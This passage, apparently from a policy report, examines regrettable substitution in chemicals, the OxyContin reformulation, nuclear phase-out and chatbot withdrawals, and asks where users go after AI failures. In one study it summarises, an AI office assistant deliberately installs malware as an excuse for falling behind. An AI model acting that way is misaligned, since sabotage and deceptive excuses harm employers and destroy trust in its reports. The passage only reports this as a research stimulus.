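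The flame retardants fit this pattern less well, because the organophosphates that replaced PBDEs belong to a different chemical family. In an older example, DDT replaced arsenic-based pesticides. DDT is chemically almost unrelated to arsenic, but it turned out to accumulate in the food chain. A substitute from a different family avoids the old chemical's fault but can still introduce a new one.

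Narrow testing is another cause of regrettable substitution. Dosunmu and colleagues warn that a substitute tested only for the original concern can move the harm somewhere else. For example, a company looking for a solvent that doesn't cause cancer could easily miss that the replacement damages nerves.

The third cause is the link between data requirements and sales volume. The European Union's main chemicals law, REACH, requires the most data on chemicals made in quantities above 1,000 tonnes a year and no registration below one tonne. *Modernizing persistence–bioaccumulation–toxicity (PBT) assessment with high throughput animal-free methods* points out that several substitutes often split the market of one banned chemical. If four chemicals that each sell 300 tonnes a year replace one that sold 1,200, total exposure stays the same but the data requirements are weaker. The GenX order had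 a similar weakness, because the tests came due as production grew.

Deadlines can also be too short for the tests to finish. A two-year cancer study that started when the EPA issued its order in 2009 would have ended in 2011, after the target date for cutting PFOA by 95%. Companies make this worse by waiting. In a European Chemicals Agency survey that Dosunmu and colleagues cite, nearly a fifth of companies said they had replaced a chemical only after a restriction took effect.

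There may be no system for detecting harm from a substitute once it is on sale. *The Minderoo-Monaco Commission on Plastics and Human Health* cites this gap as a reason to expect more regrettable substitutions in plastics.

### What regulators and companies say about the causes

The 2026 study by Dosunmu and colleagues is the most recent attempt to explain the pattern. Between November 2024 and March 2025 they interviewed 31 people with professional experience of chemicals regulation: nine from industry, seven from government, six consultants, five academics and four others. They also analysed legal and policy documents, mainly on REACH and the Stockholm Convention, the global treaty that restricts long-lasting toxic pollutants. They coded the material and grouped the codes into themes.

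The researchers conclude that regrettable substitution is a failure of the regulatory system as well as of science. Regulators identify hazards late, work in separate offices with different rules, and often lack information about how companies use a chemical. The researchers propose requiring more data on any substitute for a restricted chemical, whatever its tonnage. They also propose screening new chemicals before sale and giving the doubtful ones temporary registrations of perhaps two to five years.

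The researchers used a *purposive* sample, choosing people for their expertise, and some participants recommended others. This is a reasonable way to collect explanations from people who know the system, but it cannot show how common each view is in the profession, how often substitutions fail or which cause does the most damage. The interviewers also asked how to improve regulation to reduce regrettable substitutions, which invites answers about regulation. The proposals are the researchers' own interpretation, not a consensus among the 31 participants. Dosunmu and colleagues call for research on whether early screening works.

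### How often substitutions go wrong

*A Grand Challenge for Environmental Organic Chemistry* (Dosunmu and colleagues), citing Sweetman (2020), gives an example of a replacement that worked: alkyl sulfonates, a family of detergent ingredients. Early synthetic detergents contained branched molecules that bacteria could barely break down, so foam collected on rivers. In the 1960s manufacturers switched to straight-chain versions, which break down much faster. Although the replacement was chemically similar to the original, chemists knew which part of the molecule caused the problem and could check in the laboratory that the new version had fixed it.

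Successes like this are rarely written up as case histories, so the published cases can't show how often substitutions fail. To estimate that rate, researchers would need to list substitutions that companies had made, good and bad, and follow them all for long enough to see the results. No study appears to have done this.

Biggi and colleagues started with the first chemicals that the Stockholm Convention banned and used a chemical database to find related compounds that could do similar jobs. They collected 21,305 families of patents containing these compounds, filed between 1965 and 2014, and used software to predict the toxicity of the compounds in each patent.

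| Predicted hazard | Patent families | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persistent and highly toxic ("regrettable") | 3,943 | 19% |
| Persistent or highly toxic, but not both | 5,738 | 27% |
| Neither ("safer") | 11,624 | 55% |

The 19% figure does not measure the chance that a replacement goes wrong, because many patents never become products and the study did not check whether anyone used these compounds in place of a banned one. It could overstate the risk, since one hazardous compound is enough to make a patent "regrettable" and the dataset has about 86 distinct compounds for every patent family. It could also understate the risk, since the "safer" group can include chemicals that disrupt hormones, which is the main complaint against bisphenol S.

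Biggi and colleagues also estimate that the Convention increased the number of regrettable patents by about 150% after 2004. Their comparison group was less hazardous patents in unrelated technologies, so the estimate suggests that patents for hazardous substitutes grew faster than those unrelated patents. It doesn't show that they grew faster than patents for safer substitutes for the same banned chemicals, which were also increasing.

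The 16 failures out of 16 among the decaBDE alternatives cannot be used as a general rate either, because they concern replacements for a single chemical and come from a deliberately strict screen. The true frequency of regrettable substitution is unknown, and the four cases above are consistent with most replacements being improvements.

### Restricting a whole class

When a hazardous chemical's likely drop-in replacement is a close relative, regulators can restrict the whole family at once, so that companies can't avoid the rule by switching to a similar, untested chemical. The European Union first restricted PFOS in 2006 and then dealt with other PFAS one at a time. In 2023, five European countries proposed restricting about 10,000 PFAS together, with extra time for uses that have no workable alternative.

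The main objection to banning whole families of chemicals is that some members are safe. A ban on all alkyl sulfonates in the 1950s, for example, would have blocked the straight-chain detergents that solved the problem. PFAS also differ in how much they accumulate in the body. Industry also complains that losing a whole family at once leaves companies less time to assess replacements. That could itself cause regrettable substitutions.

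Dosunmu and colleagues reply that a class restriction should exempt members when data show that they are less hazardous. This seems the best answer to the first objection. When data are missing, a company must then test a chemical to sell it, whereas under case-by-case rules the regulator must find evidence to stop it. Society loses the benefits of safe members until someone tests them, so the policy makes most sense where many members have already proved harmful and tests are affordable. It does not prevent bad substitutions from outside the class, and may push companies towards them.

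### What carries over to AI

Several of these causes have counterparts in AI. A law firm that drops a chatbot for inventing court cases may test the next one only for invented cases. A model's retirement date may arrive before a deployer has finished testing the replacement. Different models can also share failures, as chemicals in the same family can share hazards.

The largest difference is that a chemical's properties stay fixed, while the maker of a hosted AI model can change it overnight. The studies DuPont submitted before 2009 still describe GenX, and later studies add to them, but a test of an AI model applies only to the version tested.

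The same flexibility makes some mistakes easier to undo. A maker can repair a hosted model for every customer at once, but no one can recall GenX once it has entered a river. Repairing the flagged system is therefore much more likely to work in AI than in chemistry, where changing a molecule produces a different chemical. Open-weight models are more like chemicals in this respect, because copies already in circulation keep their faults until the people running them fix or replace them.

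Problems with the chemical substitutes took anywhere from months to more than a decade to emerge, but a deployer may replace an AI model within a year or two. That is long enough to notice frequent wrong answers if someone checks the model's output. Slower harms, such as staff gradually losing the ability to do the work themselves, might become visible only after the model responsible is gone, when it would be hard to tell which of several replacements caused them.

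## Natural experiments: withdrawn drugs, power plants and online communities

A case history records what followed a withdrawal but can't show what would have happened without it. Harm may already have been rising, or something else may have changed in the same year. In a *natural experiment*, an event that researchers don't control affects some places or people more than others, and the less affected group gives a rough idea of what would have happened anyway. Researchers usually subtract the change in the less affected group from the change in the more affected one. This works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event. Researchers can't check that directly, but similar trends before the event make it more plausible.

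### The reformulation of OxyContin

OxyContin is a brand of the opioid painkiller oxycodone that releases its dose over 12 hours. Many people who misused it crushed the pills to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, stopped shipping the original pills and, without public notice, replaced them with a version that was hard to crush. The change was a repair for patients who swallowed their pills as prescribed, but it was closer to a market withdrawal for people who crushed them.

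Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states by how common OxyContin misuse was before the change. In surveys from 2004 to 2009, the share of people who reported misusing it in the past year ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. Heroin deaths followed nearly the same path in high-misuse and low-misuse states until 2010, then rose faster in the high-misuse states. By 2013, each extra percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. This implies a gap of about 2.2 deaths per 100,000 between Rhode Island and Illinois, when the national rate had until recently been about 1.

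Alpert and colleagues tested several other explanations. Misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise in heroin deaths. The result also held when they left out Florida, which was closing clinics that prescribed opioids freely. They attribute as much as 80% of the growth in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013 to the reformulation. That figure is less reliable than the comparison between states, because it depends on estimating heroin deaths in a state with no OxyContin misuse, and no such state existed.

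OxyContin misuse fell by about 40% nationally, so the new pill did much of what Purdue intended. But the study found no measurable change in deaths from all drug overdoses, and its estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate rise or fall.

Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, estimated when the national trend in heroin deaths changed. Of the months from 2009 to 2011, the most likely was September 2010, the month after Purdue switched to the reformulated pills.

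They also sorted states into four groups, according to whether oxycodone shipments and heroin deaths had been above or below the median before the change. They used earlier heroin deaths as a rough measure of how easy heroin was to buy. After the change, growth in combined opioid and heroin deaths slowed in three of the groups. In states with high levels of both, combined deaths grew slightly faster, if anything. Among states with high oxycodone shipments, the difference between those with plentiful heroin and those with little was statistically significant.

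Evans and colleagues summarise the national result as one heroin death for each opioid death prevented, but their test only failed to rule out one-for-one replacement and did not show that it happened. The slowdown in three of the four groups suggests that the new pill may have saved some lives at first.

Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, extended the comparison between states by four years and found worse results. They found that states where earlier misuse was one standard deviation (0.23 percentage points) higher had 4.7 more overdose deaths per 100,000 people in 2017 because of the reformulation. In a state of five million people, that is about 235 extra deaths that year.

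Most of the increase involved fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid that illegal suppliers used as a cheap filler in heroin. It later turned up in cocaine too. People who had moved to the illegal market in 2010 therefore faced a much greater danger than when they arrived. Powell and Pacula also looked for the main long-term benefit expected from the new pill, that fewer people would become addicted, and found no sign of it. First-time admissions for heroin treatment rose in the more exposed states.

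Powell and Pacula randomly shuffled the misuse rates among states 999 times and rarely got a result as strong as the real one. This makes a fluke unlikely, but some other difference between the states could have grown over those seven years and affected the result. The longer estimate therefore deserves less confidence than the three-year one.

### Heroin or generic pills?

Both comparisons between states treated OxyContin as the main source of misused oxycodone. Zhang and Guth (2021), in *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited*, challenged this using sales records that The Washington Post had obtained through a court order. These records list the manufacturer of each pill, which earlier public data did not. By 2006 OxyContin made up only 18% by weight of the oxycodone sold, and its share never exceeded 35% in the years covered. Most of the rest was generic oxycodone, which people could still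 crush after 2010.

Zhang and Guth measured exposure to OxyContin and to generic oxycodone separately, and compared metropolitan areas instead of whole states. They estimate that generic pills replaced about 68% of the lost OxyContin sales in areas where OxyContin misuse had been high. Heroin deaths later rose in areas with high exposure to generics, but OxyContin exposure did not predict the rise. When they left generics out of the analysis, the earlier result returned. They conclude that the reformulation had no overall effect on heroin or opioid deaths.

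This is a serious objection, because the effects of two drugs that people misuse in the same places are hard to tell apart. Powell and Pacula partly address it. They obtained separate federal data on OxyContin supply and found a broadly similar pattern, though with more noise. They also controlled for painkiller misuse in general. But they did not include generic oxycodone as a separate variable, so they did not repeat the test that made the original result disappear.

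The two sides also disagree about timing. Zhang and Guth found no statistically significant rise in heroin deaths until 2012, which they consider too late for people to have switched directly from OxyContin. Evans and colleagues date the change in trend to September 2010. Both could be right, because a small change in a trend can take two years to stand out from ordinary variation.

Evidence about individual users is mixed. Alpert and colleagues cite a small survey of OxyContin users in treatment, in which 33% said they had replaced it with other drugs and 70% of that group had chosen heroin. Pain News Network's *Did OxyContin's Reformulation Really Lead to More Heroin Use?* describes a study of national survey data that found no significant effect on heroin use among people who had previously misused OxyContin. The treatment sample leaves out people who stopped without help, and general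 surveys are known to undercount heroin use. In *Revisiting the OxyContin reformulation* (2023), Graham, de New and colleagues accept that many people moved to illegal drugs and also find evidence of a move to another product.

It is therefore uncertain how much of the heroin epidemic the new pill caused. Results on total deaths are more consistent, since none of the four main studies found that the reformulation reduced them nationally. The reformulation greatly reduced misuse of the flagged product, but on the net-risk test it did not clearly reduce deaths and may have done considerable harm.

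### Germany's nuclear shutdown

After the accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, Germany shut down more than half of its nuclear capacity. There was no control group, so Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly power plant records and machine learning to estimate how the country's electricity supply would have differed if the reactors had kept running. Coal plants and net imports replaced most of the lost output.

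Jarvis and colleagues put the phase-out's cost to society at €3 to €8 billion a year, mostly because local air pollution increased the risk of death. The commentator Pielke quotes an earlier estimate of more than 1,100 additional deaths a year, from a 2019 working paper on the phase-out. Researchers calculated these deaths from changes in pollution rather than counting them individually, so the total depends on how harmful they assumed the pollution to be.

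The main benefit of the shutdown was a lower risk of a nuclear accident, but serious accidents are so rare that this risk is hard to estimate. If a serious accident would cost €300 billion, the closed reactors would together have needed a 1% to 2.7% chance of one every year for the lower risk alone to justify a cost of €3 to €8 billion a year. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident for the phase-out to look worthwhile.

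This result compares the phase-out with keeping the reactors open. The harm from pollution would have been much smaller if cleaner power had been ready to replace the reactors, so the result doesn't show that closing reactors always increases harm.

### Reddit's app closures and bans

In July 2023 the discussion site Reddit began charging for large-scale access to its data, which put several independent mobile apps out of business. In *Reddit Rehab*, Waltenberger, Voggenreiter and colleagues (2025) identified 9,125 people who had posted in forums about six of these apps. The average number of these users active each day was 22% lower in August to November than in February to May, and they posted 16% fewer comments. Activity in ten of the site's popular forums did not noticeably change.

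Waltenberger and colleagues describe the 22% as people who left permanently because of the closures. This probably overstates the effect, because they had no comparison group of similar people whose apps still worked. In the six months before the closures, about six people a day in the sample posted their last comment. At that rate, about 1,100 people, or 12% of the sample, would have stopped over the next six months anyway. Some people clearly left over the closures, since 331 posted their last comment on 30 June alone. But most users stayed, including more than half of those who had publicly threatened to leave.

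Losing an app is a mild disruption because users can still reach the same discussions through the official app or the website. When Reddit bans a community, the discussions disappear from the site. Waltenberger and colleagues cite studies of two waves of bans on hateful communities. About 20% of the accounts became inactive after the 2015 bans, and about 15% of affected users left after the 2020 bans.

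These figures can't show whether the bans reduced abuse overall, because people who leave Reddit may regroup on another site. To find out, researchers need to measure activity and toxicity separately on the new site, since a group that posts less after moving may also be more toxic. The abuse may also reach a different audience, because a site built for the group probably attracts fewer outsiders.

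### When a withdrawal reduces harm

Demand continued after the withdrawal in all of these cases. Germany still needed electricity, and people addicted to opioids were still addicted after their pills changed. Alpert and colleagues therefore argue that treating addiction may work better than restricting a single drug. When demand persists and no good alternative exists, people may go back to what they used before. Waltenberger and colleagues cite research on academics who left Twitter for Mastodon, a rival network, and returned because Mastodon was not a suitable replacement.

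The outcomes depended heavily on the nearest alternative. OxyContin's formula changed in every state in the same month, and combined deaths failed to slow only in the states with plenty of both oxycodone and heroin. Other differences between the states may have contributed, but the pattern fits the explanation that a dangerous, easily available alternative cancels the benefit of a withdrawal.

Total harm can rise even if only a small share of users move to a more dangerous alternative. Suppose the alternative is *k* times as dangerous as the original, a share *m* of users move to it, and everyone else stops coming to harm. Total harm falls only if *m* × *k* is less than 1. In the survey of OxyContin users in treatment, about 23% had moved to heroin, so under these assumptions deaths would have risen if heroin was more than about 4.3 times as deadly as OxyContin. The real threshold was lower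 because many of the others continued to misuse opioids. Alpert and colleagues had no state-level data on heroin use, so they could not tell whether the extra deaths came from a few people at very high risk or from many at lower risk.

A broader withdrawal may not solve the problem. Zhang and Guth attribute the reformulation's limited effect partly to its narrow scope, because other companies' pills were still easy to crush. Their argument resembles the case for restricting a whole family of chemicals. But if generic pills were safer than heroin, removing them at the same time might have pushed more people to heroin. Restricting a close substitute helps only if the substitute people turn to next is safer or harder to get.

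A deployer can observe some of these conditions for AI systems. It can count how many tasks its staff still want done and test the alternatives it knows about. Counting the people who move is harder, because users who leave a restricted chatbot may turn to personal accounts or rival services that the deployer can't see. Harm is even harder to measure. The OxyContin researchers had a record of every death in the country, but no comparable record exists of the harm that AI systems cause.

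## Experiments on how people react when an AI system fails

When an AI system is withdrawn, satisfied users have to leave too, so withdrawals provide little evidence about how people respond to failure. In an experiment, researchers decide who sees a system make mistakes and compare those people's choices with the choices of people who saw no mistakes. The researchers also know how accurate each option is, so they can tell whether abandoning the system was a good decision.

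### Leaving a better algorithm

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to choose a human over an algorithm even when the algorithm is more accurate. The best-known evidence comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which describes five experiments with about 2,400 people.

In the first experiment, 361 people played a business school admissions officer. They used details such as test scores and work experience to predict how well real former students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same details. Before any money was at stake, the researchers randomly split people into four groups. One group made 15 practice predictions and saw its own errors, another saw the model's errors, a third saw both, and a fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their pay for the next 10 students would depend on their own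 predictions or the model's.

People who had seen both sets of errors were much less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen it perform. The published test statistics imply a gap of roughly 40 percentage points. Yet across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets had seen the model do better.

The effect was smaller in a second task, ranking US states by their number of departing air passengers. People's average error was almost twice the model's, and the gap in choices was about 15 percentage points. The effect also appeared when the alternative to the model was a stranger's predictions instead of people's own.

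In the first experiment, people's own predictions would have earned them $1.38 on average, while the model's would have earned them $1.78. In the larger of the two state-ranking experiments, the figures were 30 and 49 cents. This is a small-scale example of regrettable substitution, because people rejected the model over its errors and chose an alternative with larger errors.

The reaction was partly reasonable. People with no experience of the state-ranking task expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed only 6. Seeing its results made people's expectations more accurate. But people who had seen both sets of errors still expected the model to get 16 states right and themselves only 9, so a lower opinion of the model does not fully explain why they rejected it. Across the experiments, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose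 the human. People may therefore choose the worse of two options even when a deployer publishes a fair comparison.

The model was more accurate than the humans in all five experiments. The experiments therefore show that people can stop using a good system too soon, but not whether they are quick enough to drop a bad one.

### Control and explanations

People are more willing to use an imperfect model if they can change its answers a little. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked people to predict students' maths results. 32% chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentile points. In a later experiment, allowing an adjustment of 2 points raised the share from 47% to 68%. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025)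 found a similar effect with predictions of bicycle rentals, where the option to adjust raised the share from 51% to 74%.

In these experiments people knew the model's average error but chose before seeing it make any mistakes. Another experiment in the 2018 paper tested the reaction to failure more directly. About 800 people used the model for 10 predictions, which only some of them could adjust, and then learned how far off the results had been. Only those who couldn't make adjustments became significantly less satisfied and less confident. When choosing a method for the next round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model were willing to rely on it completely, compared with 12% of the others.

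The evidence on explanations is mixed. Bohlen and colleagues showed some people charts of how the model worked, which made no significant difference to how many chose it. *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (Ben David, Resheff and Tron, 2021) used a paid game about running a lemonade stand. An adviser gave perfect recommendations for several days, then told players to make 10 cups on a day when nobody bought any. Fewer people stopped taking the advice if it came with a more detailed explanation.

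Those explanations gave very little detail. One version added that the algorithm drew on several years of sales data and was 90% certain. The advice was the same in every version, so the wording alone kept people from leaving. This helped them in the game because the adviser became accurate again. But a company could use the same wording, or give customers token control, to keep them on a system they should leave.

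### Does one failure count against every AI?

In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) studied whether people who lose trust in one AI system also lose trust in others, using 13 experiments with 3,724 people. In one, people read a news story about the cuts to disabled people's home-care hours in Arkansas. Half read that an algorithm had made the cuts, and they rated how likely an algorithm doing the same job in Kentucky was to make mistakes. The other half read that a person had made the cuts, and they rated a person doing the job in Kentucky. On a seven-point scale, the average was 5.3 for the Kentucky algorithm and 4.8 for the Kentucky person. Technology workers showed a similar gap when they read about a fraud-detection system.

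Longoni and colleagues call this *algorithmic transference* and attribute it to a belief that algorithms are all much alike. Everyone in these comparisons read about a failure, so the gap could instead reflect a general expectation that algorithms make more mistakes, but one experiment provides good evidence against that. When participants also read that different contractors had built the states' algorithms, which had little in common, the rating for the second algorithm fell from 5.3 to 4.6, about the same as for a person. Telling participants that a human would make the final decision also removed the gap.

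Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, studied misconduct rather than error. Participants read about a human or AI office assistant that either behaved normally or deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind. The misconduct made people think worse of both chatbot assistants and human assistants in general, and the two effects did not differ to a statistically significant degree.

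In a second experiment, the researchers gave the assistant a name and asked participants about all AIs and all humans. The AI's misconduct raised ratings of how likely AIs were to act immorally from 2.5 to 3.6 out of 7, while the human's misconduct barely changed ratings of humans. This is weaker evidence of a double standard than the title suggests, because people know far more about humans than about AI, so one story should change their view of humans less. Even after the AI's misconduct, participants rated AIs as less likely to act immorally than humans, who scored 4.2, so their lower opinion of AI does not mean they would have preferred a human.

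### How blame affects the choice of replacement

How much blame spreads to other AI systems can determine what people switch to. Suppose someone believes that chatbot A gives bad advice 2% of the time, rival chatbot B 3% and a human adviser 4%. After A fails badly, the person's estimate for A rises by 4 percentage points to 6%. If none of that increase spreads to B, B now looks safest. If half of it spreads, the estimate for B rises to 5% and the human looks safest. In this example, the person prefers the human once more than a quarter of the increase spreads to B.

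When no human alternative is available, blaming AI systems in general for one system's failure can lead people to go without a service. Citizens usually can't choose whether a person or an algorithm handles their claim for benefits, but they can decide not to apply. Longoni and colleagues told parents and expectant parents about errors made in another state by either an algorithm or a person, then asked how willing they would be to apply for a cash benefit for poor families. Those who read about the algorithm's errors were less willing, by about one point on a seven-point scale. The study measured stated intentions, and participants did not necessarily need the money.

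Blaming other AI systems for one system's failure makes sense to the extent that the systems share faults, as applications built on the same model do. Longoni and colleagues think the algorithms of different government agencies are unlikely to resemble each other, which is plausible when different contractors built them for different purposes. That assumption is much less safe for chatbots. People who blame only one brand may switch to a rival with the same fault, while those who blame all AI may give up a safer system for a human who makes more mistakes. The experiments measured how far blame spread but did not compare that with how many faults the systems shared.

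People's reactions also depend on the kind of failure. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes research in which people judged AI by what humans find difficult. They concluded too much from an AI's failures on tasks humans find easy and its successes on tasks humans find hard. A mistake on an easy task could therefore make people drop a system that is reliable overall, and an impressive demonstration could persuade them that its replacement is safer than it is.

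### Evidence of too much trust

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found in six experiments that people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This contradicts the idea that people generally dislike algorithms, but it is compatible with the 2015 results, in which people who had not seen the model perform were more confident in it than in human predictions. People may start with high trust in algorithms and lose it quickly when they see errors.

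Longoni and colleagues cite research on brand scandals in which people reacted less harshly to the company when an algorithm had caused the harm than when a person had. A customer might therefore stop trusting a company's AI but keep doing business with the company.

Measuring only how much people use an AI system can hide two opposite mistakes. People can reject correct advice, or they can make the mistake called *automation bias* and accept incorrect advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested for both mistakes and compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Each person identified a military target in an imaginary scenario, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

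The cadets' trust in the algorithm matched the quality of its advice more closely than the public's did. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain this, but acknowledge they can't prove it. Fewer than half of the cadets they invited took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

Ignoring an AI system's good advice and accepting its bad advice can both be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Its combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. After an AI failure, staff could make both mistakes at once, ignoring good advice from the flagged system while accepting bad advice from a replacement they have not yet seen fail.

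### What the experiments leave out

When these experiments let people choose, the alternative to the algorithm was a human, usually the participant, or a mixture of human and algorithm, but never a second AI system. Longoni and colleagues asked people to rate a second algorithm but did not let them switch to it. Because people can easily move to a rival chatbot outside the laboratory, the experiments may overstate how often they go back to humans after a failure. Records of what users did after AI systems were actually withdrawn are better evidence of where they go.

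The stakes were also small and the sessions short. The 2015 laboratory experiments took about 20 minutes, and choosing the worse option typically cost participants less than a dollar. People with years of work stored in an AI system might tolerate many more errors before leaving, while someone whom a chatbot has seriously harmed might leave at once. Most of the paid experiments used predictions with a single right answer, which the researchers revealed soon afterwards. A chatbot's user may never discover that its answer was wrong, and so never react to the error.

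Employees have motives that these experiments did not reproduce. Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, presents a mathematical model in which some workers are better than an algorithm and others are worse. If only the better workers overrode the algorithm, overriding it would prove their skill, so the worse ones sometimes override it too to look competent. This is a theory with no experiment behind it, but it suggests that a deployer who treats frequent overrides as proof that a system is failing could replace a sound one.

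A more useful experiment would randomly expose people to a failure by one AI system, then let them choose between a repaired version, a rival AI, a human and doing without. The researchers would need to know how often each option fails and which faults the two AI systems share. They could then measure how many people switch to something worse, and whether telling people what the rival hasn't been tested on changes their choice.

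## Where users went when a chatbot was banned, restricted or withdrawn

Several chatbot bans, restrictions and withdrawals show what people do outside the laboratory, where they can usually switch to a rival AI system easily. The maker of the old chatbot can count the people who leave but can't tell where they go. Most outside studies rely on people who chose to post about their experience, so they are better for finding out where people went than how many went to each place.

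### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for everyone in the country on 1 April 2023, saying that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. Many people apparently looked for a way round the block.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used data from other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban. On the first working day of the ban, Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs) were 52 points higher than expected on a 100-point index. VPNs can make a user appear to be in another country. Use of Tor bridges, unlisted, hard-to-block entry points to an anonymity network, rose by about 10% over the week. Ordinary Tor use barely changed.

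*Beyond Code* (2025) found that VPN searches returned to their earlier level once Italy lifted the ban, which suggests the ban caused the rise. Neither study shows how many people reached ChatGPT through a VPN. Those who did were still using the flagged system, so the ban did not remove their privacy risk.

Programmers could also legally use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant powered by OpenAI's technology, which stayed available during the ban, according to *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). Anyone who switched to it still depended on OpenAI's models.

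### Replika and Soulmate

Replika is an app for creating an AI friend or partner. In February 2023, under regulatory pressure, its maker removed erotic role-play without warning. Users could still talk to their companions, but research cited in *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that some users mourned them as if they had become someone else.

Reddit posts give some idea of where dissatisfied users looked next. In *Technically Love*, Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi (2026) collected 3,292 posts from 2017 to August 2025 in which people described romantic or sexual relationships with AI companions. About a quarter of the posts were about platforms' rules and moderation. These users often asked for or recommended other platforms, mostly ones with looser moderation and more freedom for erotic content. Several had left a platform without giving up AI companions.

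Most of the posts (94%) came from five forums about Replika or Character.AI, another companion platform. The study therefore covers years of complaints about both services and does not isolate the reaction to Replika's change. Most users posted only once, so the researchers could not follow individuals from one app to another.

Soulmate, a similar app, closed altogether. Its maker gave users about a week's notice and no help with moving. In a study described by Do and colleagues, Jaime Banks collected written answers from 58 users around the time of the closure. They often described the loss as a death and tried to recreate their companion on another platform. Because the sample was 58 volunteers, the study can't show how common such attempts were.

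### Character.AI's bar on under-18s

Character.AI lets people talk to characters that other users created. *AI as Entertainment* (2026) cites an August 2025 estimate of 20 to 28 million monthly users, about 53% of them under 25. Parents had sued the company, in one case over a teenager's death. In October 2025 the company announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chat by 25 November but could still make videos and other content with the characters.

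No one appears to have counted how many teenagers then stopped using AI companions, moved to another app or lied about their age. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes the platform's age checks as weakly enforced and reports anecdotal evidence that young people still get in. *What Parents Can See* (2026) looked at which AI platforms people named in Reddit forums for teenagers and parents. Of 996 posts by teenagers that named a platform, 62% mentioned Character.AI and under 3% mentioned Janitor AI, a rival. These figures show which apps teenagers discussed, but not whether they moved to rivals after the ban.

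Child-safety groups had good reasons to support the restriction. In April 2025, testers for the US non-profit Common Sense Media easily got round Character.AI's protections for teenagers, so better filters alone might not have been enough. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model classified as probably written by teenagers. The posts described comfort and a chance to rehearse difficult conversations, but also emotional dependence and disruption to school and social life.

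The bar may also stop other teenagers from forming an attachment. This benefit is easy to miss because studies of upset users don't include people who never started using the chatbot.

Campaigners mainly complained that Character.AI had acted too late and done too little, which is an argument for stronger restrictions rather than for letting teenagers back in. Internet Matters, a British online safety group, told the BBC that safety measures should have been in place from the start (BBC's *Character.ai to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots*). Megan Garcia, who sued the company after her son's suicide, called its plan for age checks "meaningless" unless it explained how they would work. Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project said that adults were vulnerable too (Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025)).

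Adults may soon have to leave as well. In October 2026 the company filed for bankruptcy and said in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would close the platform if it could not find a buyer to keep it running. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) pointed out that the filing also made it unclear what would happen to millions of users' private conversations.

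### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed its predecessor, GPT-4o, for most users. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others considered it a friend or partner. After many users protested, OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language #Keep4o posts from 381 accounts over nine days. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to the model and 13% described relying on it as a tool. Relatively few described moving to another service.

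Lai explains this partly by noting that many users considered their companion inseparable from GPT-4o, so recreating it elsewhere made no sense to them. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." ChatGPT was also central to many people's work or study, which made leaving difficult. Protest was therefore their main option.

Users were angry partly because they had lost the choice. Of the 31 posts that used strongly coercive language, such as "forced", 52% made demands about rights or fair treatment, compared with 15% of posts with little or no language about losing a choice. Lai treats this difference as suggestive because so few posts used strongly coercive language.

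The shortage of migration stories is probably due in part to the hashtag, since people who had happily moved to a rival had little reason to post #Keep4o. Nine days was also a short time to find a replacement, and OpenAI's quick reversal removed much of the need for one.

Other users did move. Lee, Bo and colleagues interviewed 13 people with AI companions in late 2025 for *Large Language Lovers* (2026). At least six had decided to move a companion from ChatGPT: two to Grok, and one each to Claude, Le Chat, Gemini and a model running locally. The interviewees were unusually committed to these relationships, so their choices don't show what a typical ChatGPT user did.

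### China's companion rules

In April 2026 five Chinese state agencies issued rules for AI services that simulate a human personality and offer sustained emotional interaction. The rules, which took effect on 15 July, prohibit providers from encouraging emotional dependence and from offering virtual partners or relatives to minors.

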